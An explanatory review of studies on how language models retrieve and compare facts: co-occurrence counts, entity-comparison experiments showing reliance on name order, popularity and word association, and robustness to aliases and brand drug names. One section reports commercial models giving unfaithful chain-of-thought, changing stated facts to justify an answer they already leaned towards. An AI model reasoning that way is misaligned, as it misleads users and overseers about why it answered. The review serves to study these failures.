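Suppose a model says that Nokia owns Bell Labs, and we want to know whether it recalled this. Nokia and Bell Labs appear together in 1,744 documents in the Pile, so a model trained on it had plenty of chances to learn the fact. Google appears with Bell Labs even more often, so we would expect a model relying on the strongest association to answer "Google". Since the model answered "Nokia", it probably used something better than that association. But it may have used another cue, such as a strong link between "is owned by" and "Nokia", which the counts for this one pair would not reveal.

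If two names never appear together in the training text, the model can't have memorised a sentence that links them, so a right answer must come from combining other facts or from a guess. This reasoning holds only if the search covers all of the text and every name of both entities, because a missed nickname or spelling can make a real link look like a count of zero. How often each name occurs can also matter, as later tests with different names for the same entity show.

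A high co-occurrence count is much weaker evidence, because the model could have either recalled the fact or relied on an association between the names. Reading the documents that contain both names, as Kandpal and colleagues did for their sample, would show how many state the fact and therefore what the model could have learned, but the model might still have answered from the association.

When a model's training data is private, the best available substitute is a count from someone else's collection. This may be a reasonable substitute, since Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for the same trivia questions in five public collections and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the collections. However, trivia questions mostly concern things that many people have written about. For obscure entities, two collections could easily differ in whether they mention a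 fact at all, and these are the entities for which it would be most useful to know whether the answer was in the model's training data.

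## Comparing two entities by size, length or population

Counts of training text show what a model had a chance to learn, but not whether it uses the facts it learned. Comparisons make this easier to check. A tester can ask a model which of two rivers is longer and, in separate questions, how long each one is. If the model picks the Danube over the Nile but gives the larger number for the Nile, it apparently knew enough to answer correctly and didn't use that knowledge.

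In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues asked ten open models to compare pairs of entities. The models are unlikely to have memorised the answers, because the study's 999 rivers form almost half a million pairs, and few texts compare any given two of them.

### The questions and the measures

The researchers took ten kinds of entity from Wikidata, each with one quantity to compare, and kept up to 1,000 of the most popular entities of each kind. They sorted the entities of each kind by true value, split them into a lower and an upper half, and paired every entity with one random partner from each half, so some pairs were nearly tied and others were far apart.

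The model answered twelve versions of the question about each pair. Three wordings were for which entity had the higher value and three for which had the lower, and each was used with the names in both orders. The model also estimated each entity's value in response to three wordings, and the estimate used was the one with the highest confidence, based on the probabilities the model assigned to its own words.

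The models were Llama 3 (1 and 8 billion parameters), OLMo 2 (1, 7 and 32 billion), Qwen3 (1.7, 8 and 32 billion) and Mistral (7 and 24 billion). In the main experiment they had to answer without a chain of thought.

Lehmann and colleagues scored each model in three ways. *Pairwise accuracy* is the share of comparisons the model gets right. *Numerical accuracy* is the share it would get right if it always chose according to the numbers it gives for the two entities. These numbers can be far off and still produce the right order, as when a model gives 2,000 km for the Danube and 5,000 km for the Nile. *Internal consistency* is the share of comparisons in which the model's choice agrees with its numbers.

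Numerical accuracy was well above pairwise accuracy, so the models would have done better by following their own numbers. The smallest models' choices were barely better than chance. Pairwise accuracy rose with model size, but numerical accuracy didn't always. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B had higher numerical accuracy than some much larger models but lower pairwise accuracy, so a lack of knowledge can't explain why they chose worse.

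However, the gap between the two accuracies is probably somewhat exaggerated. Pairwise accuracy covers all twelve prompts, including those that ask for the smaller entity, which most of the models handled worse. The researchers were more lenient with the numerical answers. They used only the most confident of three answers, and when a reply contained several numbers, they kept the one closest to the truth. They had to choose because a model might mention a year or give the same height in two units, but keeping the closest number can only make the answers look more accurate.

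Internal consistency also needs a baseline. If a model gets 70% of comparisons right and its numbers rank 80% of pairs correctly, its choices and numbers would agree on 62% of pairs even if they were independent (0.7 × 0.8 when both are right, plus 0.3 × 0.2 when both are wrong). They could agree on 90% at most. A consistency of 65% would therefore indicate almost no relationship between them.

### Separating the cues

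If a model doesn't base its answer on its own numbers, it may be relying on a surface cue. Lehmann and colleagues tested three such cues, including popularity and order of mention. They measured popularity with a ranking based on Wikipedia page views. Order could matter because a model may favour whichever name comes first or second.

The last cue is word association, or how closely a name is associated with words like "longest" or "tallest" in ordinary text. They measured this with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to words so that words from similar contexts get similar lists. For each quantity, they averaged the embeddings of five adjectives for high values and five for low values, then checked which of the two averages an entity's embedding leaned towards. This cue can mislead, as when the Red Fort in Delhi (33 metres) leans further towards "tallest" than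 Colonius, a telecommunications tower in Cologne (266 metres).

The table shows how often popularity and word association point to the entity with the higher value.

| Entities | Quantity | Number of entities | Popularity points to the higher value | Word association points to the higher value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical elements | Atomic number | 118 | 24% | 50% |
| Buildings | Height | 1,000 | 50% | 55% |
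| Cities | Population | 1,000 | 63% | 61% |
| Countries | Population | 196 | 68% | 68% |
| Mountains | Elevation | 997 | 56% | 52% |
| Chilli peppers | Hotness (Scoville units) | 45 | 61% | 58% |
| People | Social media followers | 999 | 58% | 52% |
| Rivers | Length | 999 | 61% | 54% |
| Stadiums | Capacity | 999 | 65% | 51% |
| Universities | Enrolled students | 1,000 | 61% | 55% |

Always picking the more popular city would get 63% of the city comparisons right. For chemical elements, picking the less popular one would work better, because the famous elements, such as hydrogen, carbon and oxygen, are mostly light. The recognition heuristic relies on whether a name is familiar at all, but nearly all of these entities are well known, so this test concerns how famous they are.

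In real data these cues go together. Mount Everest is the highest mountain, one of the most famous, and the one that texts most often call "highest". Models also probably know its height. A raw comparison would therefore mix the effect of fame with the effects of association and knowledge. To separate them, the researchers described every comparison by four yes-or-no features:

- whether the entity with the higher value is also the more popular one
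- whether it comes first in the question
- whether word association favours it
- whether the model's own numbers rank the pair correctly.

Four such features have 16 possible combinations. For each wording of the question, the researchers counted the comparisons with the rarest combination and drew that many from each of the other 15. In the resulting subset, each feature holds in half of the comparisons, regardless of the other three.

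They then measured each feature's effect with the *risk ratio*, a statistic from epidemiology:

RR = (accuracy when the feature holds) / (accuracy when it doesn't)

A ratio of 1 means that the feature makes no difference. Here is an invented example with 100 comparisons in each cell, leaving out order and word association for simplicity:

| Invented data | Model's numbers rank the pair correctly | Model's numbers rank it wrongly |
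|---|---|---|
| Larger entity is more popular | 84 of 100 right | 60 of 100 right |
| Larger entity is less popular | 76 of 100 right | 44 of 100 right |

When the larger entity is the more popular one, the model answers 144 of 200 questions correctly (72%), compared with 120 of 200 (60%) otherwise. The risk ratio for popularity is 72/60 = 1.2. When the model's own numbers rank the larger entity higher, its accuracy is 80%, compared with 52% otherwise, so the ratio is about 1.54.

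Now suppose the data are unbalanced, and the top row has 150 comparisons with correctly ranked numbers and 50 with wrongly ranked ones. With the same accuracy in each cell, the model gets 156 of 200 right in that row, or 78%. Popularity has no more influence than before, but its ratio rises to 1.3 because the model's numbers are correctly ranked for more of the pairs in that row.

Balancing discards a lot of data. For OLMo2-32B, it kept 4,032 of 18,643 river comparisons, which is still plenty, but for eight of the ten models it kept fewer than 100 country comparisons. It kept 90 for Llama3-1B, and because 90 isn't divisible by 16, this subset can't contain every combination equally often. Some combinations were probably missing. The results for countries and chilli peppers on their own are therefore weak evidence.

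Balancing also makes the sample unusual. The model's numbers rank half of the pairs wrongly by design, even for a model that usually ranks pairs well. We can tell from the ratios which way each feature pushes the answer, but not how often a cue causes a mistake in an ordinary set of questions.

### What the choices followed

Order of mention had the strongest effect of the three cues in every model. For Qwen3-1.7B the ratio was almost 2, so it was nearly twice as likely to be right when the larger entity was in the position it favoured. In most of the small and medium-sized models, order mattered more than whether the model's own numbers were right. Popularity had ratios of about 1.1 to 1.25 and word association about 1.05 to 1.15, and both effects persisted in the largest models. The ratio for the model's own numbers reached about 1.5 in those models.

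The order ratio, unlike the ratios for popularity and word association, can never fall below 1. A model that tends to pick the first name does better with the larger entity first if the question asks which is larger, and worse if it asks which is smaller. The raw ratio (RR) would therefore be above 1 for one kind of question and below 1 for the other, so Lehmann and colleagues reported either RR or 1/RR, whichever was greater. If order has no effect, chance might produce a raw ratio of 0.95 or 1.05, and both would be reported as about 1.05. This difference is too small to matter for a ratio near 2, but an order ratio of 1.1 is only weak evidence that order has an effect.

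Another way to measure the order effect is to ask about every pair in both orders and count how often the answer changes. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) does this with checkpoints of OLMo-2 32B from different points in training. For each pair, the model can pick the first name both times, the second name both times, the right entity both times or the wrong entity both times. Where order strongly predicted the model's answers, the model picked the same position both times for most pairs, so its choice of entity changed when the names were swapped. The position effect was weak for comparisons of country area late in training. The strength of order bias can thus vary within one model, depending on the quantity compared and the stage of training.

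The popularity effect is harder to interpret than the order effect, because researchers can't change an entity's popularity the way they can swap two names. Famous entities differ from obscure ones in many ways, and the design balances only the differences it measures. It doesn't balance the size of the gap between the two entities. When the larger of two cities is also the more popular, it may be larger by a wider margin, as with Tokyo and a provincial town, and wide margins are easier to judge. Names can also contain clues about size. A building with "Tower" in its name is probably tall, and a model could use this without knowing the height or relying on fame.

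To see how much such hidden factors could matter, the researchers calculated an *E-value*:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that an unmeasured factor would need with both the cue and the right answer to explain the effect away. It is 3.28 for order in Qwen3-1.7B, and about 1.1 to 1.6 for popularity and word association. The gap between the two entities' values, for example, could easily have a ratio of about 1.5 with both. So it is plausible but not certain that popularity itself sways the models.

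The growing ratio for the models' own numbers also needs careful interpretation. A gain of 10 percentage points gives a ratio of 1.2 if accuracy starts at 50%, but 1.125 if it starts at 80%. For this reason, Lehmann and colleagues warn against comparing ratios between models, although they also say that the effect of the numbers grows with model size. A ratio of 1.5 is still far from full reliance on the numbers. A model that always followed its numbers would be wrong whenever they gave the wrong ranking, so its ratio would be infinite.

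### Predicting the choices from cues alone

The risk ratios measure each cue separately, but several cues can affect the same answer. The researchers therefore tried to predict each model's choices from the cues together, using logistic regression, a standard method that learns how much weight to give each input. The only inputs were whether the first entity in a pair was the more popular and whether word association favoured it, though the regression could also learn a general preference for the first or second name. The researchers fitted it separately for each model, quantity and wording, and tested it on comparisons not used in the fitting.

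On average, the regression predicted between 59% (Llama3-1B) and 70% (OLMo2-7B) of a model's choices. For the smallest models, it predicted better than a rule that the model always follows its own numbers. For the larger models, the rule predicted better, though the regression stayed competitive.

The comparison slightly favors the regression, because it learns from the model's past choices and can adapt to a position bias, while the rule about numbers is fixed. If a model always picked the first name, the regression would predict all of its choices and the rule only half. The small models' results therefore show that something other than their numbers drives many of their choices, but this could mostly be the order of the names, with little contribution from fame. It would be fairer to replace the fixed rule with a regression that uses both the numbers and the order as inputs.

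The researchers then sorted every choice by whether it matched the model's numbers and whether it matched the regression's prediction:

| Matches the numbers | Matches the regression | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model used its numerical knowledge |
| Yes | Yes | Either explanation fits |
| No | Yes | The model followed surface cues |
| No | No | Unexplained |

Few choices were unexplained, especially in the larger models, and Lehmann and colleagues conclude that numbers and cues account for most of the models' choices. But many choices would count as explained even if a model were guessing. If it flipped a coin, and the predictions from numbers and cues agreed on half of the pairs, each row would get a quarter of the choices, so three quarters would count as explained. This matters most for the smallest model, which had many unexplained choices and was probably close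 to guessing.

The smallest models made more choices that matched only the cues than choices that matched only their own numbers, while the larger models did the opposite. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B often followed the cues when these conflicted with their numbers, which explains why they chose poorly even though their numbers were good.

The researchers repeated the questions where the model's choice fitted both explanations, this time with the names swapped. This reverses the order cue and changes nothing else. In OLMo2-32B and Mistral-24B, about half of the choices still fitted both explanations, and about 30% now fitted only the numbers, because the model kept its answer when the regression predicted a change. In Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo2-7B, many answers changed with the order, so they had looked like knowledge only because the right name happened to be in the position the order cue favoured.

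### When the numbers win

Larger models followed their numbers more often when the numbers were reliable. The researchers compared the choices that fitted only the numbers with those that fitted only the cues, using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups.

The clearest difference was that the model's own two numbers were further apart, on a logarithmic scale, when the model followed them. This difference had a *d* of about 0.79 in the 32-billion-parameter models and only about 0.04 in the 1-billion-parameter models. When a choice fitted only the cues, the numbers tended to be less accurate or to vary more with the wording of the question. These differences were also strongest in the largest models.

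Lehmann and colleagues interpret this as a choice between two strategies, which larger models make more sensibly, and suggest that these models are developing a kind of meta-cognition, meaning knowledge about their own knowledge. But a model could produce the same pattern without choosing between strategies. Suppose it gives each entity a score, made up of a weight *a* times the logarithm of its stored number plus a bonus of 0.5 for being the more popular of the two, and picks the higher score. (These values are invented.)

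With *a* = 1, a river twice as long as the other gains 0.69 from its length, which is more than the popularity bonus. A river only 20% longer gains 0.18, which is less than the bonus, so the model picks the shorter river if it is more popular. The same formula therefore produces answers that follow the stored numbers when the gap is wide and popularity when it is narrow. With *a* = 0.1, even a tenfold difference in length adds only 0.23, so the answer follows popularity whatever the gap, much as it does in the smallest models. If real models work this way, larger ones simply give stored numbers more weight.

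There is some evidence that models use shortcuts to compare quantities. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked Qwen3 and Olmo-3 models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. These questions don't require stored facts about entities. Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and dropped sharply near ties. For metric lengths, the researchers tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one quantity. The true difference explained 69% of the variation, while which numeral was larger and which unit was larger together explained 82%. Near ties, these figures were 2% and 76%. The true difference hardly varies near ties, so it could explain little there, but the 76% is still striking. The model seems to add up separate hints from the numeral and the unit instead of converting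 both lengths to the same unit.

The link with unreliable numbers may have an even simpler explanation. If a model gives different lengths for a river when the question is reworded, the number the researchers recorded may not be the one that affected the comparison. The model might have relied on a number, but the researchers would still attribute its choice to surface cues.

### Writing out the reasoning

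A model that uses chain of thought can write out both numbers before comparing them, so its choices should match its numbers almost perfectly. Lehmann and colleagues tested this with the three Qwen3 models, allowing up to 1,024 tokens. Pairwise accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points on average, and internal consistency rose by nearly the same amount. The effects of all three cues became negligible in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models, but order still had a large effect in Qwen3-1.7B.

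Consistency remained well below 100%, so the researchers read a sample of the reasoning. The model sometimes seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to support it. At other times it skipped the reasoning, ran out of tokens, or argued from a cue. In one case, Qwen3-32B reasoned that the Krka, a river famous for its waterfalls, was probably the longer of two rivers because long rivers have room for more waterfalls.

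Often, though, the numbers in the reasoning differed from those the model gave when asked directly. When asked for heights, Qwen3-32B gave 2,160 metres for Mount Davis and 1,686 for Grand Colombier. When it reasoned about which was lower, it put Mount Davis at about 1,482 metres and Grand Colombier at 1,547, and answered Mount Davis. That answer is correct, since the true heights are 979 and 1,534 metres, and it follows from the numbers in the reasoning. But the test counts it as inconsistent because the test compares the answer with the numbers from the separate questions.

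The paper includes two more examples of reasoning, and both have the same form. The numbers the model states separately give the wrong ranking, the numbers in its reasoning give the right one, and it answers correctly. Three hand-picked examples can't show how common this is, but they do show that low internal consistency can mean two things. A model may ignore its numbers, or it may produce different numbers on different occasions.

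The numerical prompts for cities asked for the population including the metropolitan area, while the comparison prompts asked only which city had the larger population. Some cities have few people within their official boundaries but many in their suburbs, so a model could answer both prompts correctly and still be counted as inconsistent.

### Whether the model could have used the fact

The paper's title implies that the models could have used their knowledge but took the shortcut instead. They may also have had both facts but been unable to combine them without writing them down, as with many of the two-step questions. In that case, they would have relied on a cue because nothing else was available.

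In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found that small models compared two people more accurately after writing down the facts being compared. They trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people until it could state nearly everyone's birth date and field of study. Then they ranked 100 fields of study by an arbitrary "luckiness" score and trained the model further on questions about which of two people had studied the luckier field. After training on questions about 50,000 of the people, the model was right about 54% of the time on the others, when guessing would score about 50%. If it first wrote down the two fields, it was right 99.6% of the time. When comparing birth months, it was right 86% of the time without writing them down and 99% of the time with them written down.

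The model failed even though nobody in this invented world is famous, so fame can't have caused the failure. Some of the inconsistency in the river and city comparisons may therefore arise because the model fails to combine facts, which lets cues influence its answer, rather than because it prefers cues to facts it could readily use.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on real people whose birth dates it could state 99% of the time. Without a chain of thought, it correctly compared 71.1% of pairs born between 1900 and 1950, but only 52.3% of pairs born between 1900 and 1910. They suggest that the amount of training data about these people explains the difference. But birth dates in the narrower range are also closer together, which would make them harder to compare for a model that retrieves dates only roughly.

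*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) found that models could compare two written numbers perfectly when both used the same notation, so the difficulty isn't in comparing ordinary numbers. With mixed notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored between 50% and 70%, and GPT-4.1 scored 94%. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always picked the second number, an order effect that doesn't involve stored facts. Yet a simple classifier trained on the open models' internal states identified the larger number more than 90% of the time, so the models had information that their answers didn't reflect.

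*The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2024), a study of the models' internals, also suggests that stored numbers play some part in comparisons of entities. The study first removed the people and places whose birth year, death year or latitude Llama3-8B couldn't state. With the best of ten wordings, the model compared about 75% of the remaining birth and death years correctly and 56% of the latitudes. With the worst wording, it scored exactly 50% on birth years.

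They then found a direction in the model's internal state that tracked birth year, and shifted the state along it while the model processed the second name. This changed more answers than shifting it in a random direction. The effect was similar for death years and much weaker for latitudes, where the model was already close to guessing. Their measure counts any changed answer, even if the change is in the wrong direction for the shifted year. The result therefore shows that the comparison depends on this part of the model's state, but not that the model compares the years correctly.

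### Larger and newer models

No published study seems to have repeated the balanced design on a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Newer models are better at combining facts without writing them down, as the two-step questions about Tesla's age and the chemical elements showed, so they probably also make better use of the numbers they have learned when comparing entities. How much an entity's fame still affects their answers is unknown.

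*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) studies the choices a range of open models make on four sets of items, one of them US cities to compare by population. It controls for order, wording and the labels of the options. If a model looked up two populations and compared them, a single ranking of the cities should predict its choices. Across the datasets, a mixture of several rankings predicted choices better. A model that ranked cities partly by population and partly by something like fame could produce this result, but the better fit doesn't identify what the rankings are.

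The broadest test of commercial models allows a chain of thought. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. The entities were fairly obscure, and the values being compared were fairly close. Each model answered every question ten times.

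A model that compares two stored dates should answer yes to one question in a pair and no to the other. The researchers looked for pairs where the model leaned towards the same answer both times, in line with a general tendency to say yes or no to that type of question. They found this in 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but in only 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. These figures leave out milder inconsistencies, because a pair counted only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. This tendency is also a different cue from those in the balanced design, and the researchers didn't test popularity.

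The models often supported the contradictory answers by changing the facts, for example by giving the same film two different release dates. Among models with at least 30 such pairs, only the facts changed in a median of 52% of pairs, and only the argument changed in a median of 18%. For instance, when asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash said no, on the grounds that they are in different hemispheres. When the names were reversed, it said no again, but argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

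Arcuschin and colleagues consider whether the wording merely affects which facts a model recalls. They think it more likely that the model leans towards an answer and then justifies it, partly because they could detect the bias in a model's internal state before it began to reason. They also note that the changed facts are typically right for one question and wrong for its reverse. This is weaker evidence, because they selected question pairs with a large difference in accuracy, which would show this pattern whatever the cause. Differences in recall can't explain the 18% of cases where the facts didn't change.

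More reasoning didn't always reduce contradictions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking budget rose from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, its rate of contradictory pairs rose slightly. With the short budget, it gave at least one reply without a clear answer, such as a refusal for lack of information, on 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% with the long budget. About 80% of the contradictory pairs from the long budget included a question that the model had failed to answer clearly at least once with the short budget.

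## Asking about the same entity under a different name

The footballer Pelé was born Edson Arantes do Nascimento. A model that has stored his occupation as a fact about the person should be able to give it under either name, as long as it has also stored that both names are his. If it answers correctly for Pelé but not for Edson Arantes do Nascimento, either it can't retrieve the fact from the birth name, or it never stored the fact and produced the correct answer from a surface cue.

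Each name or spelling of an entity is a *surface form*. Most question sets use only one per entity, usually the title of its Wikipedia article, so a wrong answer could mean that the model lacks the fact or that it doesn't connect the fact with that name. Asking again under another name helps to distinguish these cases. The right answer stays the same, whereas replacing Pelé with a different player could change it.

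### Names from Wikipedia redirects

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for this test, called RedirectQA, in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. Its names come from Wikipedia's redirects, which forward readers from one title to another. For example, "NYT" leads to the article about The New York Times. Many redirects are labeled with the reason they exist, such as "from initialisms" or "from misspellings", so the researchers could sort the names by type.

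Some redirects aren't alternative names at all, as when the title of a book leads to the article about its author. The researchers therefore picked 33 categories of redirect that do contain alternative names, and put them into three groups:

- **Aliases and abbreviations**, such as Stevland Hardaway Judkins for Stevie Wonder.
- **Spelling variants**, such as Nicolas Sarközy for Nicolas Sarkozy.
- **Common errors**, such as Christian Ronaldo for Cristiano Ronaldo.

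They took 14,672 facts from Wikidata, covering 16 relations such as occupation and place of birth. They paired each fact with the article title and at least one redirect, which gave 30,560 fact-name pairs. Of the 15,888 pairs that use a redirect, 8,667 have an alias or abbreviation, 4,928 a spelling variant and 2,884 a common error, with a few in more than one group. They left out redirects that match the name of another entity in Wikidata, because a question about an ambiguous name may have more than one right answer.

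The 13 models were Pythia (four sizes, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters), OpenSciRef (0.4 and 1.7 billion), OLMo 2 (1, 7, 13 and 32 billion), Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 30B and GPT-4o-mini. All answered without any reference text, after seeing 15 solved examples about other relations.

### How often the answer flips

A model flips on a fact when it answers correctly under one name for an entity and incorrectly under another. All 13 models flipped on some facts. Spelling variants caused the fewest flips, aliases and abbreviations caused the most, and common errors were generally in between. Initialisms like NYT were especially hard. Longer versions of a name were easier, perhaps because they often contain most of the standard name. Larger models tended to flip less, but not in every model family or category. The patterns were much the same when Nishida and colleagues reworded the questions.

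A preliminary test added redirects to PopQA, the earlier dataset of famous and obscure entities, and compared 14,489 pairs of questions. In 23.7% of the pairs, Pythia-12B answered correctly under one name and incorrectly under the other. This figure understates the model's inconsistency, because a pair also counts as consistent when both answers are wrong, as they were in 6,775 pairs. Of the 7,106 pairs in which Pythia-12B was right under the standard name, it was wrong under the other name in about 40%.

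*Wikipediaリダイレクト情報を活用したエンティティベース質問応答データセットの構築* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2025) had already tested Pythia-12B on a smaller version of RedirectQA with 10,401 facts. The table shows the flips in each direction.

| Type of name | Right under the standard name, then wrong | Wrong under the standard name, then right |
|---|---|---|
| Aliases and abbreviations | 351 of 1,117 (31.4%) | 215 of 3,614 (5.9%) |
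| Spelling variants | 478 of 3,028 (15.8%) | 235 of 4,076 (5.8%) |
| Common errors | 52 of 181 (28.7%) | 21 of 524 (4.0%) |
| All | 870 of 4,303 (20.2%) | 471 of 8,165 (5.8%) |

The sample has so few common errors that the difference between 28.7% and 31.4% could easily be due to chance, but the gap between aliases and spelling variants is too large to be.

Changing a single letter in a name can change the answer. Pythia-12B correctly said that Carl Pavano plays baseball, but it said that "Karl Pavano" plays ice hockey. It named Warren Buffett as the father of Howard Graham Buffett, but when asked about "Howard G. Buffett" it answered Howard Buffett, apparently repeating the name in the question.

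The right-hand column of the table shows cases where the alias gets a correct answer but the standard name doesn't. Pythia-12B answered that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly gave soccer for Pepillo II, the name he used as a player. It answered that George Clanton was a boxer, but correctly gave singer for Mirror Kisses, a stage name he used earlier. Nishida and colleagues suggest that the name people treat as standard isn't always the best one for getting a fact from a model. They may be right, but "Mirror Kisses" sounds like a musical act, so a model could answer "singer" even if its training data contained nothing about Clanton.

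The percentages also make the two directions look more different than they are, because the model was wrong about most of the facts under the original name. With aliases, 351 answers went from right to wrong and 215 went from wrong to right. If the model guesses on some questions, and each guess is equally likely to be right under either name, lucky guesses would produce about as many flips in one direction as in the other. Luck could therefore account for up to 215 of the 351 failures, which leaves 136 that need another explanation. In the PopQA test the imbalance was much larger, with 2,821 flips against 608, so luck can't explain most of those failures.

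Even this imbalance doesn't prove that the model knew the facts, because standard names may contain better cues. Pythia-12B correctly classified *Neverwinter Nights 2: Mysteries of Westgate* as a role-playing game, but called "NWN2:MOW" an action game. The full title sounds like a fantasy role-playing game, a cue that the abbreviation lacks.

### The frequency of the name and of the entity

Models know more about entities that appear more often in training, but those appearances are spread over several names. Nishida and colleagues asked whether accuracy depends on how often the name in the question occurs or how often the entity occurs under any name. Only the name's count should matter if a model memorised facts separately for each name, whereas only the total should matter if it stored facts about the entity and recognised every name equally well.

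They ran a program that links names in text to Wikipedia articles over the Pile, the training text for Pythia and OpenSciRef, and over a 10% sample of the text for OLMo 2. The two counts rise and fall together, so they computed partial correlations, which measure how one count relates to accuracy when the other is held fixed. With *E* for the entity's total count, *N* for the name's own count (both as logarithms) and *A* for accuracy, the formula is:

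r(E, A | N) = (r_EA − r_EN · r_NA) / √((1 − r_EN²)(1 − r_NA²))

Here r_EA is the ordinary correlation between *E* and *A*, and likewise for the other pairs. The table shows the results for the largest Pythia and OLMo 2 models.

| Model | Count | All names | Standard names | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | Entity's total | 0.142 | 0.148 | 0.146 |
| Pythia-12B | Name's own | 0.074 | −0.009 | 0.064 |
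| OLMo 2 32B | Entity's total | 0.064 | 0.113 | 0.065 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Name's own | 0.083 | −0.032 | 0.114 |

When a question uses a name other than the entity's standard one, models tend to be more accurate if the entity is mentioned more often overall, even among equally common names. Training on text about Pelé therefore seems to help a model answer questions about Edson Arantes do Nascimento, which is evidence against purely name-by-name memorisation. But among equally common entities, accuracy also tends to be higher for more common names, so the knowledge isn't fully independent of the name.

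For standard names, the name's own count adds nothing beyond the entity's count, but the effects of the two counts are hard to separate because a standard name usually makes up a large share of the entity's mentions. The published correlations for Pythia-12B imply that the two counts correlate at about 0.83 for these names.

All of these correlations are weak. A value of 0.146 corresponds to about 2% of the variation in accuracy. For the models trained on the Pile, the analysis also covers only 4,284 of the 30,560 pairs, because the program had to find the exact name at least once. Among alternative names with more than ten occurrences, the effect of the name's own count was no longer statistically significant for Pythia and OpenSciRef, though it remained significant for OLMo 2. The entity's total count was still significant in every model. The evidence for some sharing between names is therefore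 stronger than the evidence that each name's frequency has a separate effect, and the flips are still the best evidence that names matter.

### Brand and generic drug names

Many drugs have both a generic name and a brand name, such as ibuprofen and Advil, and an exam question should have the same answer whichever name it uses. *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks* (Gallifant, Chen et al., 2024) tested whether changing the name affects language models' answers, using a dataset called RABBITS.

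The researchers started with a US government database of drug names and narrowed it to 525 pairs of one generic and one brand name. They then replaced the generic names with the brand names in two sets of multiple-choice medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA. Two physicians removed questions where the swap changed the meaning, for example because the brand is a cream and the patient in the question receives the drug intravenously. This left 726 questions, with about two swaps each.

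The 23 models were current in June 2024 or older. On average, their accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points.

| Model | Original names | Brand names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 87.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1% | 81.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.6% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 69.4% | 73.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 65.4% | 56.9% |

GPT-4 lost a net 19 correct answers out of 726 questions. More than 19 answers may have changed between right and wrong, since gains and losses cancel out in an accuracy score. Some of the figures for commercial models also look doubtful, because GPT-3.5 scored 97%, well above GPT-4.

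Gallifant and colleagues also tested whether the models could match brand names with generic names, again with multiple-choice questions. The larger models got over 97% right, which suggests that they had learned the names but failed to use them. But names that the model can't match could still explain a good part of Llama-3-70B's 7-point loss, because with two swaps per question, a 3% error rate per name would leave about 6% of the questions with at least one such name.

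The researchers suspect that the models had memorised exam questions. They found overlaps with Dolma, a pretraining dataset, for 99% of the MedQA test questions and 34% of the MedMCQA ones. The overlap doesn't explain the losses very well, because accuracy fell more on MedMCQA. A memorised question may be recognisable even with a different drug name in it, in which case memorisation would have protected the MedQA scores. Better evidence of overfitting comes from a version of Llama-3-8B with extra medical training, which scored 85% on the original questions and 70% with brand names, while the ordinary model went from 60% to 53%.

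Brand names are also much rarer in training text. In Dolma, the median generic name occurs about 137,000 times and the median brand name about 700 times.

Later tests had mixed results. In *TxAgent*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,168 multiple-choice questions about drugs that US regulators approved in 2024. GPT-4o scored 77.3% with generic names and about 70% with brand names, a figure inferred from the reported variance across versions of the test. These drugs were new, so the model had probably read little about them under any name. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) describes a related test that swapped professional and lay medical terms. Small models, including Llama 3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, lost 1.4 points on average, and GPT-4.1-nano lost nothing. But each model's score has a margin of error of about 5 points,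 so the test could have missed a loss as large as the one in RABBITS.

### When the name contains the answer

Generic drug names contain a cue to the drug's class that most brand names lack. The World Health Organization standardises their endings, so names ending in "-cillin" belong to antibiotics. Replacing ampicillin with a brand name removes this cue, so a model that scores lower after the swap may have been inferring the drug's class from its generic name.

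In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented drug names such as "dimicillin" by attaching real endings to meaningless stems. They asked ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, what each drug was. The options were the definition that fits the ending, two unrelated definitions, and "non-existent drug". Models picked the definition that fits the ending more often than when the whole name was meaningless. Asking for a chain of thought generally made them more cautious.

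The researchers then measured how much this cue contributes to answers about 653 real drugs. They compared the probability a model gives to the right definition for the real name, for a version with a meaningless stem, and for a version that is all nonsense:

ending score = (P(nonsense stem, real ending) − P(all nonsense)) / (P(real name) − P(all nonsense))

If these probabilities were, to invent some values, 0.9 for the real name, 0.7 with only the ending kept, and 0.3 for nonsense, the score would be (0.7 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or about 0.67. The ending alone would then provide about two thirds of what the name contributes. They scored the stem in the same way, and treated whatever neither part could explain as knowledge tied to the whole name.

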